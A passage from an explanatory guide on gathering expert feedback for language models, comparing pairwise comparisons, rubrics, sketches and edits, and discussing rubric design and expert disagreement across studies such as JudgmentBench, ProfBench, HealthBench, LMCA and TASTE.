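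All eight model graders that the researchers tried also did better with comparisons than with rubrics. GPT-5.4 favoured the better answer in 59.9% of comparisons but only 42.7% of rubric pairs, which is worse than a coin toss. It awarded more points to better answers, with averages of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 from the lowest level to the highest, but it also deducted more, with average penalties of 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0. The net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent answers came last. Longer answers give a grader more to find fault with, and the deductions can cancel out the credit for saying more. Dropping the penalties greatly improved GPT-5.4's rankings but made little difference to the lawyers'.

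Claude Opus 4.8 picked the better level in 89% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did. This doesn't show that it is a better judge of legal work, because an earlier Claude model wrote the answers and Opus 4.8 may just be good at recognising what that model does when prompted to be excellent.

### How much of the result was length

Recovering the intended order is useful only if that order reflects legal quality, and here it also reflected length. The intended better answer was longer in 99.3% of the original comparisons, so a lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have recovered the intended order more often than any lawyer in the study.

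Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers and repeated 300 comparisons with the lengths reversed. They kept each excellent answer and had the model write a new lower-quality answer that was longer. The lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. To separate length from everything else, the researchers assumed that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

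- before the reversal: 70.3 = 50 + quality + length
- after the reversal: 43.7 = 50 + quality − length

Solving these gives 13.3 points for length and 7.0 for quality, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' original preference. If the answers had been equally long, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one 57% of the time.

That is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because nobody scored the lengthened answers with rubrics, and length may have raised the rubric scores too. The reversal may also have changed more than length, since a longer answer can contain more useful analysis. Still, much of the apparent advantage of comparisons could come from crowds' shared preference for length. The median time of less than two minutes is consistent with this, because it is short for weighing two detailed legal documents.

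Experience didn't help lawyers to recover the order either. Those with up to seven years in practice favoured the better level in about 74% of comparisons, while those with 20 years or more did so in only 56%. The senior group had just seven lawyers, so this could be chance. But if the comparisons drew mainly on tacit legal skill, one would expect senior lawyers to do better. They may have been less impressed by length, or valued things the prompt didn't mention.

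All six qualities also varied together in the main experiment, whereas a real memo may be deep but imprecise. A follow-up with mixed qualities found a similar advantage for comparisons, but GPT-5.4 was the only judge. The study is good evidence that comparisons are faster and that these rubrics were too coarse, but weaker evidence that comparisons capture what rubrics leave out.

### Designers who ranked, commented, sketched and revised

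Comparisons came last among the four feedback formats tested at Apple. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) asked 21 of the company's designers to judge web pages written by Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model. Each designer spent ten and a half minutes on each format, so the totals show what each produced from the same amount of expert time.

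| Format | Judgments | Average time | Researchers agreed with the pair | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking two pages | 1,063 | 12 seconds | 49.2% | Worst of all |
| Written comments | 152 | 1.5 minutes | 57.3% | No gain |
| Sketches with comments | 181 | 1.2 minutes | 63.6% | Best of all |
| Revisions | 64 | 3.5 minutes | 76.1% | Clear gain |

The researchers turned each format into preference pairs differently. A ranking was already a pair. For written comments, Qwen2.5-Coder rewrote the page using its code and the designer's list of criticisms, and the researchers counted the new version as better. For sketches, designers drew a box or point on the page and attached a short comment. The researchers matched each mark to the code that produced that part of the page, so the model could make the change in the right place. For revisions, designers changed the page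 themselves in design software, and the researchers counted their version as better than the original.

Six members of the research team then judged a sample of the pairs, choosing the better page without knowing which format each pair came from. They made 695 choices, or about 174 per format if split evenly. With that split, the margin of error on each agreement rate is about 7 points, so revisions' lead over rankings is unlikely to be due to chance, but sketches' lead over comments could be.

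The researchers trained a reward model on each set of pairs, then used it to train Qwen2.5-Coder. The same six people compared pages from the resulting models, again without knowing which model had made each page.

Quantity and agreement together go some way towards explaining the outcome. If judges agree with a label a share *a* of the time, agreement exceeds disagreement by 2a − 1. Over n labels this signal adds up to n(2a − 1), while random noise grows only with the square root of n. Squaring the ratio of signal to noise gives a rough measure of what the labels are worth:

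value = n × (2a − 1)²

By this measure, the 64 revisions are worth about 17 perfectly reliable labels, the 181 sketches about 13, the 152 comments about 3, and the 1,063 rankings less than one. This is consistent with revisions and sketches having helped when comments and rankings didn't. But sketches beat revisions, even though they are worth less by this measure. Wu and colleagues think having nearly three times as many sketches made up for their lower agreement. The difference may also be luck, since the evaluation had only 405 comparisons among six models.

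Sketches probably beat comments because they were easier to act on. Designers' written comments tended to be general, such as that a page had "poor information hierarchy", which a model can interpret in many ways. When sketching, designers made more criticisms per page and kept them specific, for example by asking for larger text in a particular place. Current models are much better at revising code than Qwen2.5-Coder, so general comments might work better today.

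### Why the Apple figures flatter edits

It is easier to judge between an original page and its improved version than between two separate pages. If a designer fixes overlapping text and leaves everything else alone, almost anyone will prefer the new version. Two separate pages may each have several faults, and the choice depends on which faults matter more. Some of the difference between 76.1% and 49.2% therefore reflects the type of pair the judges saw rather than how carefully or skillfully designers made the pairs.

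Easy pairs can also teach less, since a reward model may learn to spot obvious faults without learning the finer choices that experts make. But they can evidently teach more than that. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, a reward model trained on edits matched the preferences of nine experienced writers on 66% of new comparisons.

The six researchers who designed the study also judged both the pairs and the finished models, so a model trained on labels they agreed with would tend to please them. The low agreement on rankings may mean that the designers chose carelessly at 12 seconds a pair, that the pages were nearly equal, or that designers and researchers have different tastes. Having outside designers judge the finished models would have helped to rule out a difference in taste. As in CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment, there was also no model trained on pages rewritten without human feedback.

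### How both results can be right

The two studies tested comparisons against different alternatives, which may be why their advice seems contradictory. Yang and colleagues tested them against rubrics but not edits, while Wu and colleagues tested them against comments, sketches and edits but not rubrics. Comparisons could be better than a coarse rubric and worse than a good edit.

They also chose their pairs very differently. Yang and colleagues made the legal answers differ in quality, while Wu and colleagues removed much of the difference before the designers saw the pages. Qwen2.5-Coder generated 32 pages for each description, and an automatic scorer kept the best eight so that designers wouldn't spend time on obvious failures. If quality followed a bell curve and the scorer measured it perfectly, the top quarter would have only about half the spread of the full set. The smaller the spread,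 the closer each choice is to random.

The headline figures also measure different things. Lawyers agreed 66.9% of the time with the order that the researchers built in, while designers agreed 49.2% of the time with another person, who can also be wrong. The comparable figure for lawyers is 55.3%, which is how often two of them favoured the same level. The designers' figure has a margin of error of 7 points, so the two groups may have been about equally consistent.

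The trained models' performance still suggests that the designers' rankings were weaker. If the designers had been right 66.9% of the time, 1,063 rankings would have been worth about 120 perfect labels by the rough measure above, many more than the sketches. A model trained on them should have done well, but it did worst. The most likely explanation is that most of the pages were too similar for a quick choice to mean much.

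### A rule for choosing a format

The rule below is an inference from these studies, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It depends on how much the model's responses differ, what work the annotators normally do, and how much expert time the project has.

**The quality gap.** To test whether responses differ enough in quality for comparisons to be useful, two experts can compare the same 200 pairs, drawn from the responses the project will use after any filtering. If they agree on about two-thirds or more, comparisons are the better choice. If they agree on about half, marked-up comments or edits are better, because two drafts of similar quality can both still need work. This pilot has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it can't distinguish 55% agreement from 50%. In that range, it is safer to collect some of each.

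The pilot, like a screening test, should include some pairs in which the weaker response is longer and some in which the two responses are similar in length. If agreement falls sharply on these pairs, more comparisons would mostly teach the model to write longer responses.

Among formats that suit the gap, the best choice is the one closest to what the annotators already do. Apple's designers estimated that they spent 33% of their working time on tasks like revising, 26% each on tasks like commenting and sketching, and 9% on tasks like ranking. People who correct drafts for a living, such as copy editors and supervising lawyers, should edit or mark up text. Magazine editors and grant reviewers have more practice at choosing among finished pieces, so comparisons may suit them better. No study here separated familiarity from the other differences between formats, so familiarity should count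 for less than the pilot results.

Comparisons can make up for low reliability by being quick to make. Apple's designers made about 17 rankings in the time that one revision took. By the rough measure of value, rankings would have matched revisions if the researchers had agreed with 56% of them. If a comparison takes two minutes and an edit takes 30, a law firm with 100 hours of lawyers' time could collect 3,000 comparisons or 200 edits.

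| What the firm collects | Number | Agreement with another lawyer | Rough value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of clearly different drafts | 3,000 | 57% | 59 |
| Comparisons of nearly equal drafts | 3,000 | 52% | 5 |
| Edits | 200 | 76% | 54 |

These numbers are invented, except for the 76%, which comes from the designers. They show that a few points of agreement can matter more than a fifteenfold difference in speed. They don't account for shared errors or for the fact that pairs made from edits are easier.

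When the material is long, it makes sense to ask for the comparison, its strength and marks on the worst passages together, because an annotator who has spent seven minutes reading two responses can add the marks in another half a minute. When the material takes seconds to judge, as with the web pages, a judgment with marking takes about six times as long, so the project should save marking for close pairs.

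A rubric is the right format when the project's staff need to know which requirements a response failed, or when someone outside the project must check the reasons for a score. It is a poor way to rank responses that all meet the requirements. The firm in the example could use a short rubric to reject drafts that miss the governing clause or cite a case that doesn't exist, then have its lawyers compare or edit the drafts that pass.

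## Writing a rubric that captures expert judgment

The rubrics in *JudgmentBench* did little to rank legal answers, because most answers earned the same points. A team can avoid this by building its rubric from responses that its experts have already told apart. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect 20 to 30 real responses to each kind of task, good and bad, from the models the project works with.
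2. Ask two or three experts for an overall verdict on each response before they see any criteria.
3. Straight after each verdict, ask what in the text drove it and what change would have reversed it.
4. Turn the reasons into draft criteria.
5. Apply the draft to new responses and check whether the scores put them in the same order as the experts' overall verdicts.
6. Rewrite the criteria that fail, then test again on another fresh batch.

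Nobody seems to have tested this sequence as a whole, but several studies bear on its order.

### Why verdicts come before criteria

People who write criteria first tend to change them once they start grading. They need criteria to begin, but grading shows them what their criteria are. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, they asked nine developers who work with language models to check how well a model had picked out the named people, companies and places in 100 tweets. A software tool suggested criteria and collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each output. Five of the developers wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had.

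Two of the developers graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and both found it useful. One of them said the prompt alone would not have revealed all the rules. A developer who had started with criteria said afterwards that everyone should have to look at 20 examples first.

Some of this drift is learning, and some may be a lowering of standards. One developer hadn't thought about hashtags until the model copied "#Nike" in some outputs and wrote "Nike" in others, so grading exposed a gap in the original criterion. Two other developers first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. A useful check is to ask whether the expert would accept work from a junior colleague that met only the looser criterion. If not, they have probably got used to what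 the model does.

Drift also means old and new scores are no longer comparable. One developer twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades. It is better to number each version of the rubric and regrade earlier responses whenever a criterion changes.

Experts seem to edit criteria well once they see real cases. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a study of a scoring tool called Attune, one participant noticed that blood loss is more serious in children than in adults and added age to the criteria. Others deleted criteria that overlapped or were too specific. The tool in *ValiAssist* (2026) lets programming teachers correct real feedback, then infers criteria from their corrections. The teachers still needed to see how an inferred criterion would apply to other cases, because they remained responsible for the feedback.

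Starting from responses has a drawback, though. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay users and five language models to write criteria twice, once from the prompt alone and again after reading three responses. After reading, all the groups wrote criteria about things the responses contained. The experts drew most on their professional knowledge when they had only the prompt. For a question about breakfast cereals, one dietitian wanted less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. One model wrote a criterion requiring "a detailed assessment" of added sugars, which almost any answer could be said to give. These were 2024 models with minimal instructions, so current ones may do better.

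An expert who starts from the responses may not notice something that every response leaves out. To catch such omissions, one expert can use the prompt alone to list what a good response must contain, while the others judge the responses without a list. The team can then add to the rubric anything on the list that the other experts missed.

### Turning one vague criterion into three

Suppose a law firm's rubric for client emails includes the criterion "gives practical advice". Any fluent email seems to pass it, and two lawyers could apply it differently without either being wrong. The firm asks its lawyers to explain their earlier verdicts. One rejected an email because it listed four options and recommended none. Another noticed that an email told the client to object "promptly" without giving the deadline of 14 March. A third faulted an email for urging the client to sue over a sum smaller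 than the legal fees.

| New criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Recommends one action for the client to take first | 4 |
| States that the client must object by 14 March | 5 |
| Recommends suing without weighing the likely award against the cost | −6 |

Each line is a yes-or-no item that tests one thing, and a grader can answer it from the line and the email, without looking up the deadline or reading the rest of the rubric.

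The negative criterion describes the fault, so "yes" means the fault is present. Graders are more likely to misread "does not recommend suing without weighing the cost", where "yes" means the email is fine. Negative points are best kept for things a response should not contain. An email that leaves out the deadline already loses 5 points, so a penalty would count the same fault twice. Penalties also need testing on long responses, because they caused GPT-5.4 trouble with the legal answers.

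The deadline criterion works for only one task. A version for the whole domain might read "states the correct deadline for any action the client must take". The firm could reuse that on every email, but each grader would then have to work out the correct deadline. A rubric for one task therefore takes more expert time to write but less expertise to apply than a rubric for a whole domain. ProfBench, HealthBench and LMCA divide the work between writing and applying a rubric very differently.

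### ProfBench

Experts did most of the judging for *ProfBench*, a set of professional tasks from the chip company Nvidia, when they wrote the criteria. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 professionals in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting to create 80 tasks of the sort they might give a junior colleague. Each task took 10 to 20 hours. The professional wrote the request, then wrote 15 to 60 criteria for it (30.6 on average), and then graded reports written by three models. Every criterion had a written justification and a weight from 1 to 4. The professionals were not allowed to use language models.

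A reviewer with experience in the same field checked each stage and could send the work back several times. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some point, even though the writers had passed a test of their expertise and often earned more per hour than in their usual jobs. In one physics task, several criteria used symbols that only earlier criteria had defined. This was a fault because the model grader is given a single criterion and the report, without the other criteria or the original request. A project that skips review would probably keep many such faults.

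The finished criteria were very clear. When two other professionals from the same field regraded 1,127 response-criterion pairs, the kappa was 0.912. But clear criteria can still be wrong, and nobody wrote a second rubric for the same task to see how much the two overlapped. One criterion requires a memo on how a vaccine fund raises money from investors to state that vaccines are among the world's most successful and cost-effective health investments, a point that a good banker might reasonably leave out.

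The tasks also suited the method. The researchers asked for tasks that didn't need creative answers, because they considered originality too subjective to measure. Only 3% of the criteria concern style, and a typical chemistry criterion specifies a pH of 9.05, plus or minus 0.05. The professionals finished their criteria before grading any responses. This reverses the order recommended above, but it is less risky when the answer is a number. The high kappa is therefore weak evidence about how well yes-or-no criteria would capture good prose or a promising idea.

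Some mistakes seem to have survived review. One criterion requires a report to identify "the mechanism of the ylide formation" as a reaction called SN2. The model grader marked this criterion as unmet, and Wang and colleagues count that as the grader's error. But in the standard account, the SN2 reaction makes a phosphonium salt, and a base then removes a proton from the salt to make the ylide. The grader followed the criterion's wording, which looks wrong. Another criterion requires a particular reaction "in diethyl ether". The report described the reaction in one place and named the solvent in another, and the grader missed the connection. Separate criteria for the reaction and the solvent would at least have limited the error to one of them.

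A more general weakness of the weights is that one critical failure barely lowers the score. About half of the criteria have a weight of 3 and nearly a quarter have a weight of 4, so an average task is worth about 90 points. A report that fails one critical criterion and meets all the others still scores about 96%. If one failure should disqualify a report, the rubric needs a gate, a criterion that sets the whole score to zero when a report fails it. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a set of Chinese medical cases with 30 criteria each, instead gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than 10 criteria. This threshold catches thin answers, but a thorough answer with one dangerous mistake can still get credit.

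### HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle medical conversations, mixes criteria for single conversations with criteria that apply to many. *ClinConsensus* reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI summaries for medical searches, used 41,180 HealthBench criteria, of which 85% were specific to one conversation and 30% described content to avoid.

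*GAPS* (2025) criticises this approach because the physicians gave no transparent reason for ranking one point above another, and offers a system that generates criteria from clinical guidelines. Guidelines make the reasons easy to check, but they contain only what a profession has already written down, and projects hire experts largely for knowledge that hasn't been. Nvidia's researchers asked for a written justification with each criterion, which partly solves the problem and takes less work.

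HealthBench also includes 34 shared criteria, such as whether a response refers emergencies to hospital or asks for missing information. Several physicians applied these to the same responses, so their verdicts show how far experts agree when they use the same wording. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians and found that they disagreed about whether a response met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so two of them would disagree by chance in about 35% of cases. These two rates of disagreement give a kappa of a little under 0.4 across all the criteria.

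This is far below the 0.912 for ProfBench, probably because it is harder to judge whether a response asked for enough context than whether it gave the right pH. Criteria on seeking context had the most disagreement, at 30.0%, while those on expressing an appropriate degree of uncertainty had the least, at 19.2%.

Rewriting the criteria that cause the most disagreement may not achieve much, because differences between the 34 criteria explained at most 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Differences in physicians' strictness weren't the main cause either, since differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

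Gaps in the conversations mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out information, compared with 13.2% where there was no such uncertainty. Where only the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4%. Before refining a criterion, a team should therefore check that the request contains the facts an expert would ask for, such as the patient's age or current medication. If facts are missing deliberately, because a good response would ask for them, the team should write that into the criterion. Gaps in the conversations still explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained.

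Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone won't raise the limit on agreement among physicians, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. They compared 34 criteria that HealthBench's makers had chosen because physicians broadly endorsed them. If none of these is very vague, the comparison can't show how much vagueness reduces agreement. Also, 94% of the cases had only two graders, and no physician graded the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may come from physicians who would have graded the same case differently a week later.

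### LMCA

Many philosophical questions, such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory, have no known answer and no accepted method for finding one. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) built the dataset described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* to measure how well models reason about such questions. Each item in the dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), pairs a text that takes a position with a critique of that position. Experts rate the critique without answering the underlying question.

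People who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on the strength of an argument. One objection to utilitarianism is that it breaks down when the amount of happiness is infinite. Utilitarians and their opponents can both see that this is a serious problem for some versions of the theory but hardly matters for versions limited to finite cases. Philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet they broadly agree on which arguments a textbook should include.

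One rubric covers the whole dataset, with seven dimensions that raters score from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What the rater decides |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what it means |
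| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

To get the overall score, the rater multiplies centrality by strength, then adjusts the result for qualities such as insight and clarity. The product measures how much the critique weakens the position, whereas adding the two scores would reward a critique for thoroughly refuting a trivial detail. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either one is enough to make Z true, so Z is 75% likely. If X were false, Z would be only 50% likely, a loss of one-third, so an attack on X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique makes X half as likely, its strength is 0.5. The product is 1/6, which matches the fall in Z's probability from 75% to 62.5%.

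Multiplying centrality by strength also removes a disagreement that doesn't matter. Suppose a critic argues that a voting system is bad because it fails an important test, but the test turns out to be unimportant. One rater might see a weak attack on a central claim (centrality 1, strength 0.2), while another might see a successful attack on a minor claim (centrality 0.2, strength 1). Both think the critic's argument did little damage, and both products are 0.2. Raters disagreed in this way so often that Cooper and colleagues compare them only on the product.

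The rubric tells raters what to look for, but recognizing it still takes skill. One position is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". Two of the three raters gave this a strength of 0 and the third gave it 0.1, because reporting a moral belief is not the same as endorsing it. Another critique is that calling all her beliefs true amounts to saying that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. All three raters gave that a strength of 1. Claude Opus 4, applying the same rubric, gave the first critique 0.9.

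Much of the rubric consists of rulings on awkward cases. An appeal to authority doesn't raise the strength score. A bad example attached to a sound argument lowers the correctness score but usually not the strength score. If a position is ambiguous, the critique has to work against the plausible reading least favorable to the critique. A rubric for a whole domain can accumulate rulings like these, since each one applies to every later item.

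LMCA depends heavily on one person. In the 2025 version, Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the 951 critiques and supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings. The team compared her ratings with other people's, using a weighted average of the differences on the 0-to-1 scale. Caspar Oesterheld rated 209 of the same critiques, and his ratings differed from hers by 0.139 on average. Ratings from GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed from hers by 0.208.

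In a further test, four to six people rated 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores, then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. Their original ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and their final ratings by 0.058 to 0.069. Some convergence is bound to happen when people talk, although the raters were told to change a score only for reasons related to the argument. More encouragingly, raters who held opposite views on whether one critique's conclusion was true still agreed closely about how strong the critique was. However, four of the six raters also co-wrote the paper, and philosophers from another tradition might have rated the critiques differently.

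Cooper also rechecked most of her own scores before the discussion. This alone reduced their distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She had models' ratings for comparison, but felt they added little beyond a second look. For a project with one main expert, paying that expert to recheck their scores may be the cheapest improvement available.

The dataset has since grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. That is still only about one and a half ratings per critique, so more than half of the critiques must have a single rater. The makers estimate that the best possible grader would reach a correlation of about 0.85 with the experts' overall scores.

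A model could also do well on LMCA without following the arguments. The researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong, and critiques by language models are disproportionately weak. A reward model trained on these ratings could learn to favour length and the researchers' style. The raters didn't see who had written a critique, but it was often obvious when a model had, so the same cues may have influenced their ratings too. A team making a similar dataset should commission some long, polished critiques that fail and some short, clumsy ones that succeed.

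Whether to write a rubric for each task or one for the whole domain depends largely on the number of responses to each request. An expert takes about 5 to 15 minutes each time to rate a short LMCA item. A ProfBench task takes 10 to 20 hours of expert time once, and a model grader can then apply the criteria to any number of reports. At 10 minutes per rating, an expert could complete 90 ratings in 15 hours. Task rubrics therefore suit reinforcement learning if yes-or-no criteria can capture what matters, because a model may answer the same request hundreds of times. A domain rubric suits a project with many different requests and a few responses to each.

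### What experts leave out

All these designs assume that experts can explain at least part of how they judge. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help a model score like a particular expert. Nine experts had scored business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers used model editing, which changes a small part of a model's weights, to make Llama 3.1 8B imitate each expert. In one version they supplied only the expert's professional background, and in another they added the expert's own account of how they assign scores.

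The added criteria usually made the imitation worse. Averaged over the nine experts, the model matched the expert's score exactly 29.4% of the time with background alone and 26.3% with the stated criteria added. The match rate fell for seven experts, by 0.8 to 13.3 percentage points, stayed the same for one and rose by 2 points for one. Adding the experts' explanations of some example scores lowered the average further, to 24.3%. If the criteria made no difference, at least seven of the eight changes would be drops by chance about 4% of the time, so the direction is probably real, though some of the drops are tiny.

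Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied on tacit knowledge that their criteria didn't capture. But the experts wrote the criteria after scoring, so they may have been describing reasons they thought of later. Their standards may also have changed. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, they gave the same score only 37.5% of the time, though no score changed by more than one point.

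The method itself may also have caused the harm. Researchers developed model editing mainly to change facts, such as who holds an office, and a small model may make poor use of a long description. Nobody checked whether an irrelevant paragraph of the same length would have done as much harm. The study is a good reason to ask for criteria at the moment of judgment, but it doesn't show that a strong model grader would do better without them.

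Experts can also leave things out even when they try to be complete. In a 2014 study by Sullivan and colleagues, three surgeons taught an emergency operation to open a patient's airway. They left out about half of the actions and more than 70% of the decisions on a full list of steps. Skilled people do much of their work automatically, which makes it hard for them to notice what they are doing.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for recovering some of this knowledge. The interviewer takes the expert through a task or a real case in order, asking at each decision what the expert noticed, what else they considered and what a beginner would get wrong. When asked questions of this kind, the surgeons described 66% of the steps, up from 44%. Researchers recovered the neonatal nurses' cues in a similar way.

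Experts probably forget many of the same steps, because the same steps become automatic for everyone in the trade. Three experts who each described 66% of the steps would therefore probably miss more between them than the 4% expected if they forgot steps independently. The list of steps in the surgical study also came from interviews with surgeons, so it leaves out anything that none of them mentioned.

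For a rubric, the interviewer can show the expert two responses that the expert ranked differently and ask what would have to change for the worse one to win. This is easier to answer than a general question about what makes a response good, and the answer is often already close to a criterion. If the interviews miss something, the team will tend to see responses later that score well but that experts reject. The team can find these responses only if it keeps asking for an overall verdict alongside the rubric score, and each one is a reason to question the expert again.

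## Handling disagreement among experts

Two lawyers can mark the same letter against the same rubric and still disagree. Suppose the letter advises a client to settle a dispute, and only one of the lawyers approves of it. There are at least five possible reasons:

- One of them overlooked a clause in the contract.
- One knows about a recent ruling that the other hasn't read.
- They know the same law but expect the judge to react differently.
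- They expect the same outcome, but one cares more about the client's relationship with the other side.
- The instructions didn't say whether the letter was for the company's owner or its in-house lawyer, and they made different assumptions.

When two lawyers disagree because one missed a clause or didn't know about a ruling, the project can point out the clause or share the ruling. If they disagree because the instructions were unclear, it can rewrite them. A difference in values should stay in the data, because neither lawyer has made a mistake. If the lawyers make different forecasts, the project should record both, preferably as probabilities, because nobody knows yet which will turn out to be closer to the truth.

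*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes noise, which comes from slips and unclear guidelines, from signal, which comes from annotators' beliefs and experience. The distinction is useful, but nobody can tell from two conflicting labels whether the disagreement is noise or signal, so someone has to ask the annotators.

Some disagreements are only apparent. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist settled the cases where two annotators gave different answers about a patient's record. In one category of these cases, both answers were correct but gave different amounts of detail. Having a senior person decide works well when the record contains the answer, but in matters of taste it makes that person's taste the standard.

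### What the TASTE researchers disagreed about

The most detailed evidence on expert disagreement comes from TASTE, a test of research judgment that Baig and colleagues built in the Anthropic Fellows Program. They recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three short proposals for each of 45 research questions.

Four researchers judged each set of three proposals. Working alone, they gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence in judging the set as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements for about 12 minutes per question, and both members revised their own scores. The two pairs didn't discuss the proposals with each other, so the team could compare each researcher's judgments with those of two people who hadn't influenced them.

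The team recorded the discussions and had a language model, Fable 5, summarise 129 disagreements and sort them by main cause. The last column below gives a suggested response, which is not part of the study.

| Main cause | Share | What a project can do |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Let them correct the score |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Rewrite or drop the item |
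| It was unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% | Clarify the instructions |
| One didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% | Share the work |
| They had different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% | Record both forecasts |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% | Keep both judgments |
| Other | 19% | Ask again |

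By this count, 37% of the disagreements had causes that a project could fix, and 44% came from different forecasts or priorities. The split is approximate, because a model sorted the disagreements and Baig and colleagues don't report checking its labels against human ones. Differences in values are also harder to spot in a transcript than misreadings, because they can look like arguments about facts. Some of the different forecasts may have come from gaps in knowledge, since the researchers sometimes judged proposals outside their own areas. Baig and colleagues recommend giving experts work closer to their specialities.

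### What discussion did to agreement

The rise from 53% to 68% in agreement with the other pair, mentioned earlier, does not match the full results because it compares two different sets of judgments. The 53% covers all judgments before discussion, while the 68% covers only the strong-confidence judgments after it, about a fifth of the total.

| Stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
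|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement. Across all confidence levels, agreement fell by four points, which could easily be chance. The rise from 59% to 68% among strong-confidence judgments could also be chance, because with only 70 comparisons before discussion and 58 after, the margin of error on the difference is about 17 points.

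The difference between confident and less confident judgments after discussion is harder to dismiss. Strong-confidence judgments matched the other pair 68% of the time, and the rest matched it about 44% of the time. Before discussion, the figures were 59% and 52%. Discussion may have helped the researchers learn which of their judgments to trust. Someone who discovers that they misread a proposal, or that a colleague has a good argument they can't answer, may keep their score but lower their confidence. That would make confidence more informative without making the average judgment better.

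Baig and colleagues also checked whether averaging would work as well as discussion. For the strong-confidence judgments made before discussion, they averaged each researcher's scores with their partner's. Agreement was 57%, no better than without averaging. This suggests that the discussions contributed something beyond a second opinion, although the check had only 44 comparisons.

The gain was also uneven. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 strong-confidence comparisons made after discussion, with an agreement rate of 62%, compared with 59% for all their judgments before discussion. The rate for the other six researchers who contributed rose from about 52% to 75%, but the later figure is based on only 28 comparisons. The result is promising enough to try to reproduce in a pilot, but a project shouldn't count on gaining 15 points.

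The process takes a lot of expert time. Each researcher spent 90 minutes judging the proposals for five questions and another 60 minutes discussing them. The whole project took about 90 hours of researchers' time, including 36 hours of discussion. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, so each pair took roughly an hour.

### Requiring a clear difference in score

The team's other filter kept only pairs that a researcher had scored at least two points apart. Among strong-confidence judgments after discussion, it raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals that answered the same question, but left only 18 comparisons.

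To get more comparisons, the team also compared proposals that answered different questions. If a researcher gave one proposal a 4 and another a 2, the first counted as preferred, even without a side-by-side comparison. Often only that researcher and their discussion partner had scored both proposals. The team therefore randomly picked a score for each proposal from another researcher who hadn't discussed it with the first, and checked which score was higher. Requiring a two-point gap raised agreement from 64% to 79% and left 135 comparisons. This method probably underestimates agreement a little because researchers use the scale differently.

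The two filters left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. The team limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Agreement on these was 77%, but could have been from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the team dropped. A stricter measure, which uses only outside researchers who scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 of the 92 pairs. Without the four most common proposals, agreement falls to about 70%.

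The best of the 19 models tested, Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. It was right on 69% of pairs where the proposals addressed different questions, but only 31% where they addressed the same question. With the question hidden, its accuracy on same-question pairs rose to 47%. The model seems to have favoured whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although it was instructed to ignore this. The same-question figures are rough because there were only 18 such pairs.

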